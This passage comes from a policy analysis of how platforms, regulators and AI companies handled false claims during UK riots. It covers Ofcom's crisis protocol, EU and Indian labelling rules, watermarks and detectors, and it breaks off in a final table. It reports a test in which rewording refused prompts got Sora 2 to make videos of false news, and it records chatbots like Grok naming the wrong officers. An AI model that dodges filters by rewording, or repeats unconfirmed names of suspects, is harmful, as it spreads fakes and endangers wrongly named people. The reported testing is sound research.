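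Moderators can act on calls to violence without knowing who committed the crime. The Belfast message that told men to "be prepared to fight" was just as dangerous whether or not the suspect was a migrant. Moderators also had more time to act than with most rumours, since the list of meeting places was on Facebook at least ten hours before people were due to gather. Yet platforms often left such material up. In the Demos data, posts that explicitly threatened minorities had 92.7 million views and were still online almost a year after the riots.

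Platforms have a harder decision when a post gives only a place and a time. The list of protest locations that Tommy Robinson shared before the Belfast riots would look much like a list for a peaceful march. Moderators would need to know about the more violent version on WhatsApp to see the danger, and they might learn of it only from the police or a member of the group.

### Comparing the measures by delay

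The table shows several measures applied to the invented rumour. The 50 per cent figure for notes is close to what Slaughter and colleagues found for the fastest quarter, and the other effects are assumptions.

| Measure | Starts at | Assumed effect | Total shares by 10 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38,720 |
| Prompt to think before sharing | 6 p.m. | Each share leads to 10% fewer new ones | 13,850 |
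| Circuit breaker or emergency ranking | 7 p.m. | Each share leads to 20% fewer new ones | 9,240 |
| The same | 9 p.m. | The same | 28,130 |
| Removal of every copy | 9 p.m. | No further shares | 11,330 |
| Community Note on every copy | 9 p.m. | Half of later shares prevented | 25,030 |
| The same | Next morning | The same | 38,720 |

A weak prompt in place when the rumour starts does almost as well as deleting every copy three hours later. Platforms also can't realistically delete every copy, because people post screenshots and reword the claim.

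Most of the delay comes from deciding whether a claim is false. A platform could avoid this delay by switching on its emergency settings in response to the event rather than to the claim. Staff at X or TikTok could have known by early afternoon on 29 July 2024 that someone had stabbed children in Southport, almost a day before the police announced that the name was wrong. The settings would then have slowed every post about the attack, including true ones.

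### Who else gets slowed down

Early claims are sometimes right. People who guessed from the Belfast video that the attacker was a migrant had no official confirmation, but they were correct. A measure that slows unconfirmed claims would have slowed theirs too, and some people would have taken the delay as proof of a cover-up.

A general limit on resharing does more harm to witnesses. In 2011 the man whose girlfriend had rung her hospital ward in Birmingham helped to end a rumour with a tweet that such a limit would have slowed. A platform could exempt the police and established news organisations. But in Jakarta the most important footage showed a police vehicle running over a delivery driver, and that exemption would have favoured the institution under criticism. Governments that want to suppress a lawful protest could also press a platform to declare an emergency. Short time limits and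 a public record of when the settings went on and off would make such misuse harder to hide.

Most of these measures do not work in private groups. The Telegram group Southport Wake Up had no ranked feed to adjust and no Community Notes, and Belfast's list of 26 locations spread on WhatsApp. Forwarding limits can slow such messages, and an app can close a group that someone has reported. Otherwise platforms have to wait until people copy the message to a public page, as happened in Belfast.

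### What platforms have kept and dropped

By late 2026 the largest platforms relied more on notes and less on lowering the reach of disputed posts than they had in 2020.

| Measure | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Community Notes | X has kept them and added AI writers. Meta uses them in the United States, and YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features |
| Professional fact-checks that can lower a post's ranking | Meta ended them in the United States in 2025. It reportedly renewed contracts elsewhere for 2026, with less money |
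| Lowering a post's ranking while fact-checkers look at it | Meta has dropped this in the United States |
| Limits on forwarding | WhatsApp has kept them |
| Removing misinformation likely to lead to imminent physical harm | Meta has kept this |

No large platform appears to have adopted a general rule that pauses every fast-spreading post until someone has checked it.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries in crisis, partly because the notes appear too slowly. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated that June, Meta was still considering which countries outside the United States should get them. It confirmed that it would keep removing misinformation likely to contribute directly to a "risk of imminent physical harm". A post that falsely named a child's killer could fall under that rule, but only if Meta's staff recognised within hours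 that the name was wrong and that people might act on it.

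## Ofcom's crisis protocol and the law on false claims

British law largely leaves companies to decide how to handle false claims. Meta decides whether a false name is dangerous enough to remove, and X decides how many volunteers must agree before a note appears. Since 2 November 2026, however, official codes under the Online Safety Act 2023 have advised many companies to have a written crisis plan. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, announced this advice on 9 June 2026, hours before rioters burned the first bus in Belfast.

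### What a platform has to prepare

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an "extraordinary situation" that seriously endangers the public in the UK. The danger must also be linked to a significant increase, on the platform concerned, in content harmful to children or in illegal content involving terrorism, hate, harassment, threats or foreign interference. Posts may create the danger, or an event such as a murder may set off the posts. A crisis can be confined to a single town.

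The measures apply to services where users share material with one another. A large service (one with more than about 7 million monthly UK users) needs a protocol if it has at least a medium risk of hosting such content. A smaller service needs one only if its risk is high. Each company assesses its own risk. Ofcom included smaller services because illegal material often starts on them and moves to larger ones. A website like Channel3 Now, which publishes its own articles, is not covered, but the platforms where people shared its Southport story can be.

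A large platform that follows the protocol would do the following:

1. It monitors warning signs of its own choosing, such as news reports, information from the police or a jump in complaints.
2. It decides whether a crisis is happening, or is likely to happen, on its service.
3. If so, it deploys a response team that includes senior staff, along with measures such as extra moderators or keyword searches, "as soon as reasonably practicable".
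4. It opens a dedicated channel through which the police can contact it.
5. When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that is sooner, it records its key decisions and assesses how well the protocol worked.

These measures do not give Ofcom or the government the power to declare an emergency, although some people who responded to Ofcom's consultation feared they would. Ministers already had a separate power, under section 175 of the Act, to have Ofcom issue notices requiring platforms to state publicly what they are doing about a threat to the public. A platform must take such a notice into account, but it can still conclude that there is no crisis on its service. Ofcom argued that a surge may overwhelm one platform and miss another, and that no outside body can see all their internal data around the clock.

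The police channel may open too late. A platform is required to open it only after deciding that there is a crisis, but the police may know of the crisis first. Ofcom estimates that setting up the channel takes one or two days of staff time. In Belfast, less than 22 hours passed between the stabbing and the first burning bus, so a sensible platform would set up the channel in advance. Small services are not required to have one, because the police might otherwise have to manage hundreds of channels.

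Ofcom expects all this to be cheap.

| Task | Small service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | £700 to £4,800 | £4,600 to £10,900 |
| Training the team | £500 to £1,000 | £2,600 to £10,100 |
| Setting up the police channel | Not needed | £200 to £1,000 |
| Analysis after a crisis | £1,200 to £2,400 | £7,000 to £25,000 |

By these figures, a large platform would spend at most £47,000 on its protocol and its first crisis. Ofcom assumed a team of five to ten, but Full Fact objected that one large platform had told MPs it used more than 100 staff during the 2024 riots. Ofcom replied that its figure covered only the core team and that the platform would also move existing moderators to the crisis. The low cost makes it hard to argue that the protocol burdens a company like Meta, but it also suggests that Ofcom does not expect such a company to change much.

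Companies do not have to follow the codes. A company that does counts as having met the corresponding duties in the Act, and one that uses another method must record how that method meets them.

### From the 2024 riots to November 2026

Ofcom started work on the protocol on 23 October 2024, the day after Dawes's letter about the riots, according to its reply to a records request, *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The consultation ran from June to October 2025. After Ofcom announced its decision in June 2026, the government laid the draft amendments before Parliament, and neither House rejected them within the 40 days allowed. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's record of the Act's progress, reports that Ofcom issued the amendments on 12 October and that they would take effect three weeks later. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists the previous codes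 as superseded on 2 November, so the measures are now in force. They took effect more than two years after Southport, and after the riots in Southampton and Belfast.

For evidence from 2024, Ofcom relied mainly on press reports and on ISD's account of the Southport rumour. Several respondents to the consultation said the link between online posts and violence was unclear. Ofcom answered that its definition of a crisis "does not assume that online content automatically causes offline harms", only that some illegal content increases in a crisis and can add to the danger. Ofcom's press release, *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026), goes further and states that online content "fuelled violent riots". The protocol needs only the more cautious claim, because platforms already have a duty to act on incitement to violence whether or not anyone can show that it caused a riot.

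Demos, the think tank that studied Community Notes during the riots, wanted platforms to respond within eight hours. If the eight hours had started with the Southport attack, they would have ended at about 7.45 on Monday evening, three hours after the false name appeared on X and roughly a day before the crowd attacked the mosque. Ofcom accepted Demos's evidence that harmful posts surge in the first hours, but decided there was too little evidence to support one time limit for every service.

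In June 2025 Ofcom had also proposed that platforms' recommendation software hold back material that showed signs of being illegal until someone had reviewed it. Posts usually spread until a moderator stops them. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), published on 16 November, announced a measure on removing illegal content from children's recommended feeds. It mentions only children's feeds, so it is unclear whether adults will get similar protection. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, laid this and other amendments before Parliament the same day, and they cannot take effect until Parliament has had time to consider them. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology that would detect a broader range of harms.

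### The letter about Belfast

On Wednesday 10 June 2026, the morning after the worst of the Belfast violence, the protocol was one day old and had no legal force. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026) told platforms they did not need to wait for Parliament before adopting it. Ofcom said that those with crisis plans should follow them, and that all should "act now to address illegal content". It reminded them of their duty to remove such content quickly once they knew about it, to employ enough moderators for a sudden rise in demand, and to deal first with posts that were especially serious or likely to go viral. It was also contacting individual companies where it saw particular risks.

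The letter did not tell platforms which posts to remove, and did not mention false claims. This emphasis was reasonable for Belfast, where the list of meeting places did more to bring about the riot than the rumours about the victim, and where a message telling men to "be prepared to fight" was probably illegal. But that message had been circulating since the early hours of Tuesday. By the time Ofcom wrote, crowds had already gathered and 27 people had lost their homes.

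The letter's effect is difficult to judge. Ofcom set no deadline and did not ask platforms how many posts they removed or how quickly, so the letter gives no basis for comparing their conduct before and after it. There was less disorder on Wednesday evening than on Tuesday, but much of the city had shut down by then and police knew what to expect. Even a platform that removed every copy of the list that afternoon could not have reached the people who had already seen it.

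When asked, Ofcom said it held no record of why it had chosen an open letter over formal action. It said it had never chosen between the two, because the letter did not rule out further steps. X may provide more useful information. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), X submitted its first quarterly report in October on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. If such reports give daily figures, Ofcom could see whether X responded more slowly during a riot.

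### Why most rumours are legal

Several organisations asked Ofcom to make the protocol cover misinformation. Ofcom refused because its codes can only help companies meet their duties under the Act, and those duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children. A claim can be false, widely believed and dangerous without falling into either category. British law would probably treat material from the recent riots as follows.

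| Post | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| A call to set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers | Illegal, and Lucy Connolly went to prison for one |
| A threat to kill a wrongly named police officer | Illegal |
| A post that gives the wrong officer's name, without a threat | Usually legal, though the officer might sue |
| A claim that the Southport attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker | Usually legal |
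| A poster for a protest near a mosque | Usually legal |
| An AI video of a march that never took place | Usually legal |

A falsehood can become part of an illegal post, for example if the writer uses it to stir up racial hatred. But the moderator would then remove the post because of the hatred, so the same false claim could stay up if it were written in the neutral tone of Channel3 Now. Grok's replies in Southampton raise a similar problem, because a chatbot's wrong answer about who was at a crime scene is not necessarily illegal, even if the protocol covers the service. Ofcom accepts that the protocol may cover some generative AI services if they work like a platform for sharing posts, and X is such a platform anyway.

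The protocol could still slow some rumours indirectly. A response team searching for threats against asylum seekers will come across the false story behind them, and the platform can then choose to lower the story's ranking under its own rules.

### The offence of sending a false message

The Online Safety Act made some disinformation a crime. Under section 179, in force since January 2024, it is an offence to send a message knowing it to be false, without a reasonable excuse, if the sender intends it to cause physical harm or more than trivial psychological harm to people likely to see it. Recognised news publishers and licensed broadcasters are exempt, and the maximum sentence is less than a year.

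Each part of the definition excludes many of the people who spread rumours before a riot. Most of them copied a claim from someone else, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that they knew it was false. A publisher seeking advertising money may not care whether a story is true, but the definition requires knowing that it is false. The sender must also intend to harm people likely to see the message, which fits a hoax bomb threat better than a lie that turns its readers against their neighbours.

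Police used the offence after Southport, with mixed results. In August 2024 a court jailed a man for three months for a TikTok livestream in Derby in which he pretended that rioters were chasing him. He had made up the chase, so he knew the claim was false. The owner of the X account Artemisfornow was a much harder case. Police arrested her that month over the post naming Ali Al-Shakati, which she said she had copied from someone else, but released her without charge in September for lack of evidence.

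In its 2025 consultation, Ofcom supported the crisis measures partly by citing a woman's conviction for false communications, but she had not been convicted. After the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, pointed out the error, Ofcom apologised and confirmed that police had arrested her but released her without charge. It kept the measures because the case was only one piece of its evidence. The mistake counts against asking a regulator to judge what is true, though it does not weaken the case for a team that removes death threats.

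The best-known prison sentences for online posts that summer were for other offences. Connolly pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred. Ofcom also cites the case of a woman who went to prison after calling for people to blow up a mosque. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anything was false in either case.

AI could make section 179 slightly easier to use, because someone who generates a picture of an attack on a hospital knows the attack in the picture did not happen. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the person intended to cause harm, and people who share the picture may believe it is real. The offence does not apply to someone who lives abroad and posts from there, such as the Pakistani producer who made anti-Muslim videos for British audiences.

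### What MPs wanted instead

In July 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the Act did not protect the public from legal but harmful misinformation. It thought the riots would have gone much the same way even if every part of the Act had been in force. The committee blamed a business model in which platforms earn advertising money from whatever content attracts attention. It recommended that platforms rank misleading posts lower if they could do serious harm and fact-checkers had assessed them, and that a new body, independent of the industry, regulate digital advertising. It also wanted the law to cover generative AI services explicitly.

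The government mostly declined in its reply that October. It said that the Act already covered AI-generated content on regulated services, and it rejected new legislation on generative AI and a new advertising regulator. The point about AI is correct, since an illegal post is illegal whether a person or a program wrote it. But it does not address the committee's concern about chatbots that give a false answer to one user at a time, where nobody shares anything.

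The committee's proposal on ranking would also have been hard to apply on the first evening of a crisis, when fact-checkers have few official facts to work with. The proposals on advertising might have had more effect, since the owners of Europe Invasion had income to lose before, during and after the riots.

The committee then asked Ofcom to bring misinformation and generative AI into the crisis protocol, with the result already described. In a later written answer, *Internet* (Narayan, May 2026), the technology department said that the government would review whether the Act's crisis powers were "fit for purpose".

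### Too much power, or too little?

According to Ofcom's summary of its submission, the Free Speech Union argued that Ofcom's idea of a crisis went further than the Act and could lead to "overzealous responses". It also objected to broad terms such as "hate" and "harm". Ofcom's answer to that objection is fairly strong, because both words refer to categories that the Act and the codes already define. The objection about overzealous responses is harder to dismiss, because Ofcom concedes that a company may put speed before accuracy in a crisis and remove legal posts, including political speech and journalism. Ofcom considers a higher risk of such mistakes proportionate because crises are rare and dangerous.

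Even a fairly accurate moderation team can make many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write 100,000 posts about an attack and 2,000 are illegal. Moderators remove 90 per cent of the illegal posts and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the legal ones. They have removed 1,800 illegal posts and 4,900 legal ones, so nearly three quarters of their removals are wrong. If they took longer and wrongly removed only 1 per cent of the legal posts, that would be 980 posts, about a third of all removals.

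Users can appeal, but a post restored a week later comes too late for the discussion it was part of. After the Southampton footage came out, many people had legitimate criticisms of the police to make that same evening. One respondent asked for a rule that platforms quickly review and restore lawful posts in a crisis. Ofcom declined, saying it was not recommending a different approach to moderation during a crisis, and pointed to its existing measures on appeals. That answer is weak because Ofcom had just accepted that moderation during a crisis might involve more mistakes.

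Other critics thought the measures required too little. The Online Safety Act Network, which follows the Act's implementation, objected that companies choose their own warning signs, and wanted clearer standards for activating a protocol and responding quickly. It also asked whether Ofcom had assessed how well platforms' existing crisis plans worked before building on them. Ofcom replied that it had looked at current industry practice, but gave no figures on results. Some large platforms told MPs in February 2025 that they already had such plans. If one of them could assign more than 100 people to the 2024 riots, the lack of a team was not the main problem on that platform.

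Full Fact pressed for plans that dealt openly with misinformation, and for fact-checkers to get live data from platforms during an emergency. It had proposed a five-level severity scale so that platforms could take modest steps before a full crisis. Ofcom thought several levels would add complexity and might delay the response. Civil society groups also wanted platforms to promote reliable information. Ofcom encourages this but did not include it in the protocol.

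The critics who want more have the better case on transparency. A company assesses its own risk, decides whether there is a crisis, chooses its response and then reviews its own performance. It need not publish that review or send it to Ofcom unless Ofcom asks. Ofcom gives commercial confidentiality as a reason, but a company could leave out secrets and still publish when it activated its team, how many posts it removed and how many it later restored. The Free Speech Union could also use this information to check whether its fears were justified.

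### The European Union's crisis powers

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves more of the decision to public authorities. Article 36, which lawmakers added after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, allows the European Commission to order very large platforms and search engines to act in a crisis. Under Article 48, the Commission helps companies draw up voluntary protocols before a crisis.

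| | Ofcom's protocol | Article 36 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Each company | The Commission, if a board of national regulators recommends it | Set out in each protocol |
| Who is covered | Large services with medium or high risk, and small ones with high risk | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Mainly the same very large services, if they take part |
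| What the company does | Follows its own plan | Assesses its part in the threat, takes measures and reports to the Commission | May display official information and name a crisis contact |
| Time limit | 90 days | Three months, which the Commission can extend by up to three more | Set out in each protocol |

Ofcom took the EU's definition into account when it wrote its own, and both require extraordinary circumstances and a serious threat. But the EU's definition, in Article 36, also covers threats to public health and requires the threat to affect the whole EU or a significant part of it. A riot in one city might therefore count as a crisis for Ofcom but not for the Commission.

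The more important difference is that Article 36 can cover legal falsehoods. The Commission can ask whether a platform's service contributes significantly to a serious threat without first showing that the posts are illegal. A false name that was drawing crowds to mosques across several countries could qualify, and the platform might respond by ranking the posts lower instead of deleting them. The company chooses the measures, but they must be effective and proportionate, and the Commission monitors how it applies them.

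This is closer to what Full Fact wanted from Ofcom, but the free-speech objection to it is stronger, because a public authority would be acting against lawful posts. The Commission has so far been cautious. During the French riots of October 2026, it urged platforms to deal with calls for violence but announced no formal proceedings. Even a less cautious Commission would first need a recommendation from the regulators, who are unlikely to agree on one during the first evening.

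## Safeguards in AI models and in the files they make

Regulators and platforms can respond to a fake picture of a riot only after someone posts it. The company whose software makes the picture can act earlier, by refusing the request or by marking the file so that others can recognise it as AI-made. Some of these companies also run chatbots that people use to check whether a picture is real.

### Refusing the request

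An image or video generator can check both the user's request and the finished output. Before generation starts, a filter estimates whether the request breaks the company's rules. Afterwards, another program examines the picture, or frames from the video, and can block it if it shows something forbidden, such as a real politician. The output check is useful because an innocent request can produce a harmful picture. Both checks need a threshold, and a stricter threshold blocks more fakes but also more legitimate work.

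Requests for pictures of riots are hard to judge because a film director, a satirist, a news graphics team and a hoaxer may all want the same picture. The harmful part is often the caption, which is not part of the request. In the fake picture of an attack on a Birmingham hospital, only the caption called the men migrants. A request for hooded men with axes in a broken doorway could have come from someone planning a crime drama. Many other fakes show ordinary marches, which a rule against violent scenes would not cover.

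Requests to show the hidden faces of people in news photographs are easier to judge. The result can only be a guess, as with the AI pictures "unmasking" the federal agent in Minneapolis, so a rule against such requests would block little of value.

In early tests, video generators produced videos of most false stories. In June 2025, the magazine TIME used Google's Veo 3 to make a realistic video of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple. That October, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested OpenAI's Sora 2 for the company NewsGuard (*OpenAI’s Sora*, 2025). They used 20 false claims that had spread in the previous three weeks, leaving out those about named officials, whom Sora was supposed to refuse to depict. If Sora refused a request, they reworded it up to twice.

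| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Video at the first attempt | 11 |
| Video after rewording | 5 |
| No video | 4 |

Sora's filter stopped nearly half of the claims at first but only a fifth in the end, so it would have deterred a casual user much more than a persistent one. Sora refused to show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. Yet earlier that month, three Sora videos that people cited as evidence of police detaining and pepper-spraying anti-fascist protesters had received millions of views. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not explain why Sora allowed some scenes and refused others.

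Rules also vary between companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself. You can too* describes a "patchwork of restrictions" on pictures of public figures and sensitive political scenes, so if one tool blocks a request, a user can try another.

The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from fakes that people spread. A year after the Sora test, someone used OpenAI's tools to make the picture of the robbed French couple, and the company's filters did not block it. One picture does not show how often the filters fail, because nobody outside the company sees the requests it refuses.

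AI companies could tighten their filters for a day or two after an attack, for example by refusing to generate realistic pictures of unrest in the town concerned. Platforms can make similar temporary changes with emergency ranking settings. This kind of filter might have stopped the fake images of the Portsmouth protest, but not a picture made without naming a town and given a location only in its caption.

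### Marking the file

An AI generator can mark the pictures it makes in three ways. The simplest is a visible logo, which viewers often miss or do not understand. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) examined a clip of a television reporter watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole in Mexico City. Many people took it for real news despite the Veo logo in the corner. Tariq's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* (2025) reported a Google logo in a wave of fake protest footage that August. The three viral Sora videos still had their logos. Anyone can also crop out or cover a logo.

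The second way is to attach a signed record to the file. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and companies often call these records Content Credentials. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software writes a record of which tool made the file, when, and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
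3. It signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key that belongs to the company.
4. A checker uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, then recalculates the fingerprint to see whether the file has changed.

The signature makes a record hard to forge, but the record is still easy to lose. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploading, resizing, converting or taking a screenshot of a file can remove or break the record. A record with a valid signature can also be incomplete. Ordinary editing can produce a file whose record names a human author but omits the use of AI.

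The third way is a hidden watermark. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels too slightly to see, in a pattern that matching software can find. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot. The watermark contains much less information than a signed record, so the two work best together. If the record lists a human author and the watermark indicates AI, a checker that reads both will detect the conflict.

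| | Signed record | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it tells a checker | Who signed it, which tool made the file, when, and what edits followed | That a particular company's tool made or altered the file |
| After a platform removes attached data | Lost | Usually survives |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| After resizing or conversion | May be lost or broken | Often survives |

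OpenAI itself assessed the watermark's durability. A durable watermark may still not withstand deliberate attempts to remove it, and OpenAI accepts that people can sometimes strip both kinds of mark.

More companies adopted these marks in 2026. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May and to audio in July, and in October it extended its marking to text in the European Union. Adobe attaches C2PA records automatically, and users cannot turn this off for files that the new laws cover. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its chatbot Claude. Text watermarks generally work by slightly changing how often the model picks certain words, so they need a fairly long passage, and a post that names a suspect in a dozen words is too short.

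OpenAI also has a public tool that looks for its marks. OpenAI says the tool supports images, audio and PDFs, but not video, and finds only marks from the company's own products. It rightly gives no conclusion when it finds no mark, because an unmarked picture may be a photograph, a fake whose mark was removed, or an image from another company's generator.

### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people will not upload a riot picture to a checking tool, so the marks do little good unless platforms read them and display a label. In March 2026, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do this. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material.

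| Platform | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits.

Many of the remaining failures occurred because the three AI companies recorded the same fact in different places, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record, but used different versions of the standard. Meta used an older field that photographers' software has long read. LinkedIn checked only C2PA, so it recognised OpenAI's and Google's files but missed Meta's. Pinterest read both places but could not interpret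 Google's version. Both platforms therefore recognised files from two of the three companies, which would explain their scores of 67 per cent.

A platform that read all three formats could therefore have labelled nearly everything in the test. IPTC's managing director told Indicator that platforms had the talent to do this "tomorrow" and needed only the will. But the test used fresh files from major companies, and nobody had tried to remove the marks, so labels would probably be rarer on fakes that people had copied and edited. The test also left out X, Facebook and Telegram, which were more important in the riots than LinkedIn or Pinterest.

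Partial labelling may also mislead people, because someone used to seeing AI labels could take an unlabelled fake for a photograph. If a platform labels only half of its AI pictures, a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real.

### Detecting fakes without marks

Other detectors look for traces of AI in the picture itself, such as unusual textures or inconsistent lighting. They work without the cooperation of the company that made the generator, but they can only estimate whether AI was involved. Most chatbots are poor substitutes for these detectors. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three on Sora videos without the visible watermark. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT, which is made by the same company as Sora, failed 92.5 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini failed 78 per cent of the time.

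Even a good detector can mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people upload 10,000 clips during a riot and a detector flags 95 per cent of the fakes but also 2 per cent of the real clips.

| Fakes among the 10,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of flagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

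In the first row, two thirds of the clips the detector flags are real, because real clips far outnumber fake ones. A company that tested the same detector on equal numbers of real and fake clips would get the result in the last row, and could truthfully advertise that 98 per cent of its warnings were correct.

Unlike the detector, a watermark check mainly errs by missing fakes. If 60 of the 100 fakes still have a watermark, and the check wrongly finds a watermark in 1 of every 10,000 real clips, it will flag 60 fakes and about one real clip, and miss 40 fakes. Its warnings are reliable enough for automatic labels, while the detector is more useful for choosing which clips a person should examine first.

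Wrongly labelling real footage as AI-made can do serious harm. If software had labelled the video of the police vehicle in Jakarta this way, the police would have gained the liar's dividend without having to deny anything.

### Chatbots and breaking news

A viewer who sees no label may ask a chatbot. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Chatbots may do worse in the first hours after a false claim appears. Full Fact tested several on fake or miscaptioned material and found that some gave correct answers only after Full Fact had published its fact checks. For example, every model that was wrong at first about a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair answered correctly after the fact check was published.

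OpenAI told Full Fact that improving accuracy was a priority, but objected that the researchers had used its interface for software developers, which differs from ordinary ChatGPT. That is a reasonable objection to the error rate, since the two may search the web differently. But any chatbot that depends on fact checks will struggle with claims that no one has checked yet.

In the first hours, therefore, a chatbot needs rules for answering when it lacks reliable facts. Three would have helped in the cases so far:

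- It should not name a private person as a suspect, or as an officer at a scene, from a picture or from users' posts. It should wait for the police or a court. A news report is not always enough, since 7 News named the wrong man after the Bondi Junction attack.
- It should state plainly that the authorities have not confirmed a fact, before giving any other details.
- It should show where a claim came from and when. A user who sees that every source is an anonymous post from the last three hours has a reason to wait.

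The first rule would have stopped Grok from repeating the names of the wrong officers in Southampton, and from naming the wrong suspect after the shooting of Charlie Kirk. A chatbot following it would sometimes withhold a correct name for a few hours, but that seems a small loss because few people need a suspect's name so soon. The rule should lapse once officials confirm a name, or the chatbot would be withholding the names of people whom a court has already identified.

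Grok's later replies called the Southampton identification a mistake. Grok may have corrected itself because it found new articles, as in the correction Full Fact observed, rather than because its rules had changed. It is unclear whether xAI has since changed how Grok answers such questions.

### Labelling laws

The European Union's AI Act now requires some of these safeguards. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI in the EU have had to mark its output in a machine-readable form and provide a way to detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, but that extension has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

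To show that they comply, companies can follow a voluntary code that the Commission published in June. Under the code, they should generally use several layers of marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Layering makes sense because signed records and watermarks have different weaknesses.

People who use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to add a label that viewers can see or hear without special tools. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the law, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one and includes realistic places and events as well as people. The fake video of migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower would probably count, but a video of a sphinx flying over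 the tower would not. Obviously satirical or fictional works need only a less intrusive label.

These duties leave large gaps for a riot:

- Private individuals who post deepfakes on social media for personal reasons do not have to label them. Those who regularly earn money from their posts do, even if they live outside the EU, unless the posts reach people there only through channels they could not foresee or control. Posting on the open internet is enough, so the duty could cover the producer in Pakistan who made anti-Muslim videos, even though he aimed them at Britain. EU regulators might still find it hard to collect a fine from him.
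- Platforms that only pass on other people's files have no duty under these rules to keep or show the marks. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to, and notes that the Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to address risks from AI material.
- A hidden mark has to inform people no later than their "first exposure" to the content, which the guidelines interpret as the moment when someone decides to check it. Someone who believes a picture may never check.
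- A chatbot must make clear that it is an AI, but this part of the Act does not require its answers to be correct. Southampton users who tagged Grok already knew what it was.

India's rules put more of the burden on platforms. The government announced them on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). Large platforms must ask users whether a post is AI-made, use technical measures to check the answer, and label AI-made posts, according to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. Platforms must also remove content within three hours of a request from the authorities, according to Hairsine's *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (2026).

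The rules had been in force for seven months when the clash in Ujjain happened. It is unclear whether the videos that police called AI-made had labels. The three-hour removal deadline would probably have been too long for Monday's posts, because people were throwing stones about an hour and a half after news of the work on the mosque spread. Requests on Sunday to remove the first call to gather could have had more effect. The deadline also gives a platform little time to question an official who wants lawful criticism removed.

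China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-made content to carry both a visible label and information hidden in the file. Platforms must look for that information and warn users about posts they suspect are AI-made, even when the poster has not declared it. This addresses the gap the EU left, but automatic warnings based on suspicion can mislabel genuine footage, as in the detector example. Such errors are especially worrying in China, where the government censors news of protests.

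### Material that escapes the safeguards

Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so that anyone can run the models on their own computer. A user can then remove the filters and, in many cases, the step that adds a watermark. The EU's duties apply to providers of complete open-source systems, but not to providers of separate components, such as a model that someone else still has to build into an application. The Commission encourages component providers to add marks too. Even if they all did, somebody who wanted an unmarked picture could use an older copy of a model.

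Most people who make fakes for money probably won't go to that trouble while ordinary tools give them what they want. The makers of the Birmingham and French pictures used commercial generators and left the watermarks in. So marking can work against many hoaxers, though a determined one can avoid it.

Many of the false claims contained no AI-generated material to mark. In the Southport case people typed the false name, and in the Southampton case they used an old photograph of real officers. Signed records could help with miscaptioned footage if cameras added them to genuine pictures. A record showing that footage of a burning house was filmed in Ballymena in 2025 would have disproved the claim that it showed a fire in Belfast a year later. But this would have worked only if the camera had signed the file, every app that handled it had preserved the record, and viewers had seen it.

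The table sets out the safeguard most likely to have made a difference in each case, assuming that it worked as intended.

| Case | Most useful safeguard | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
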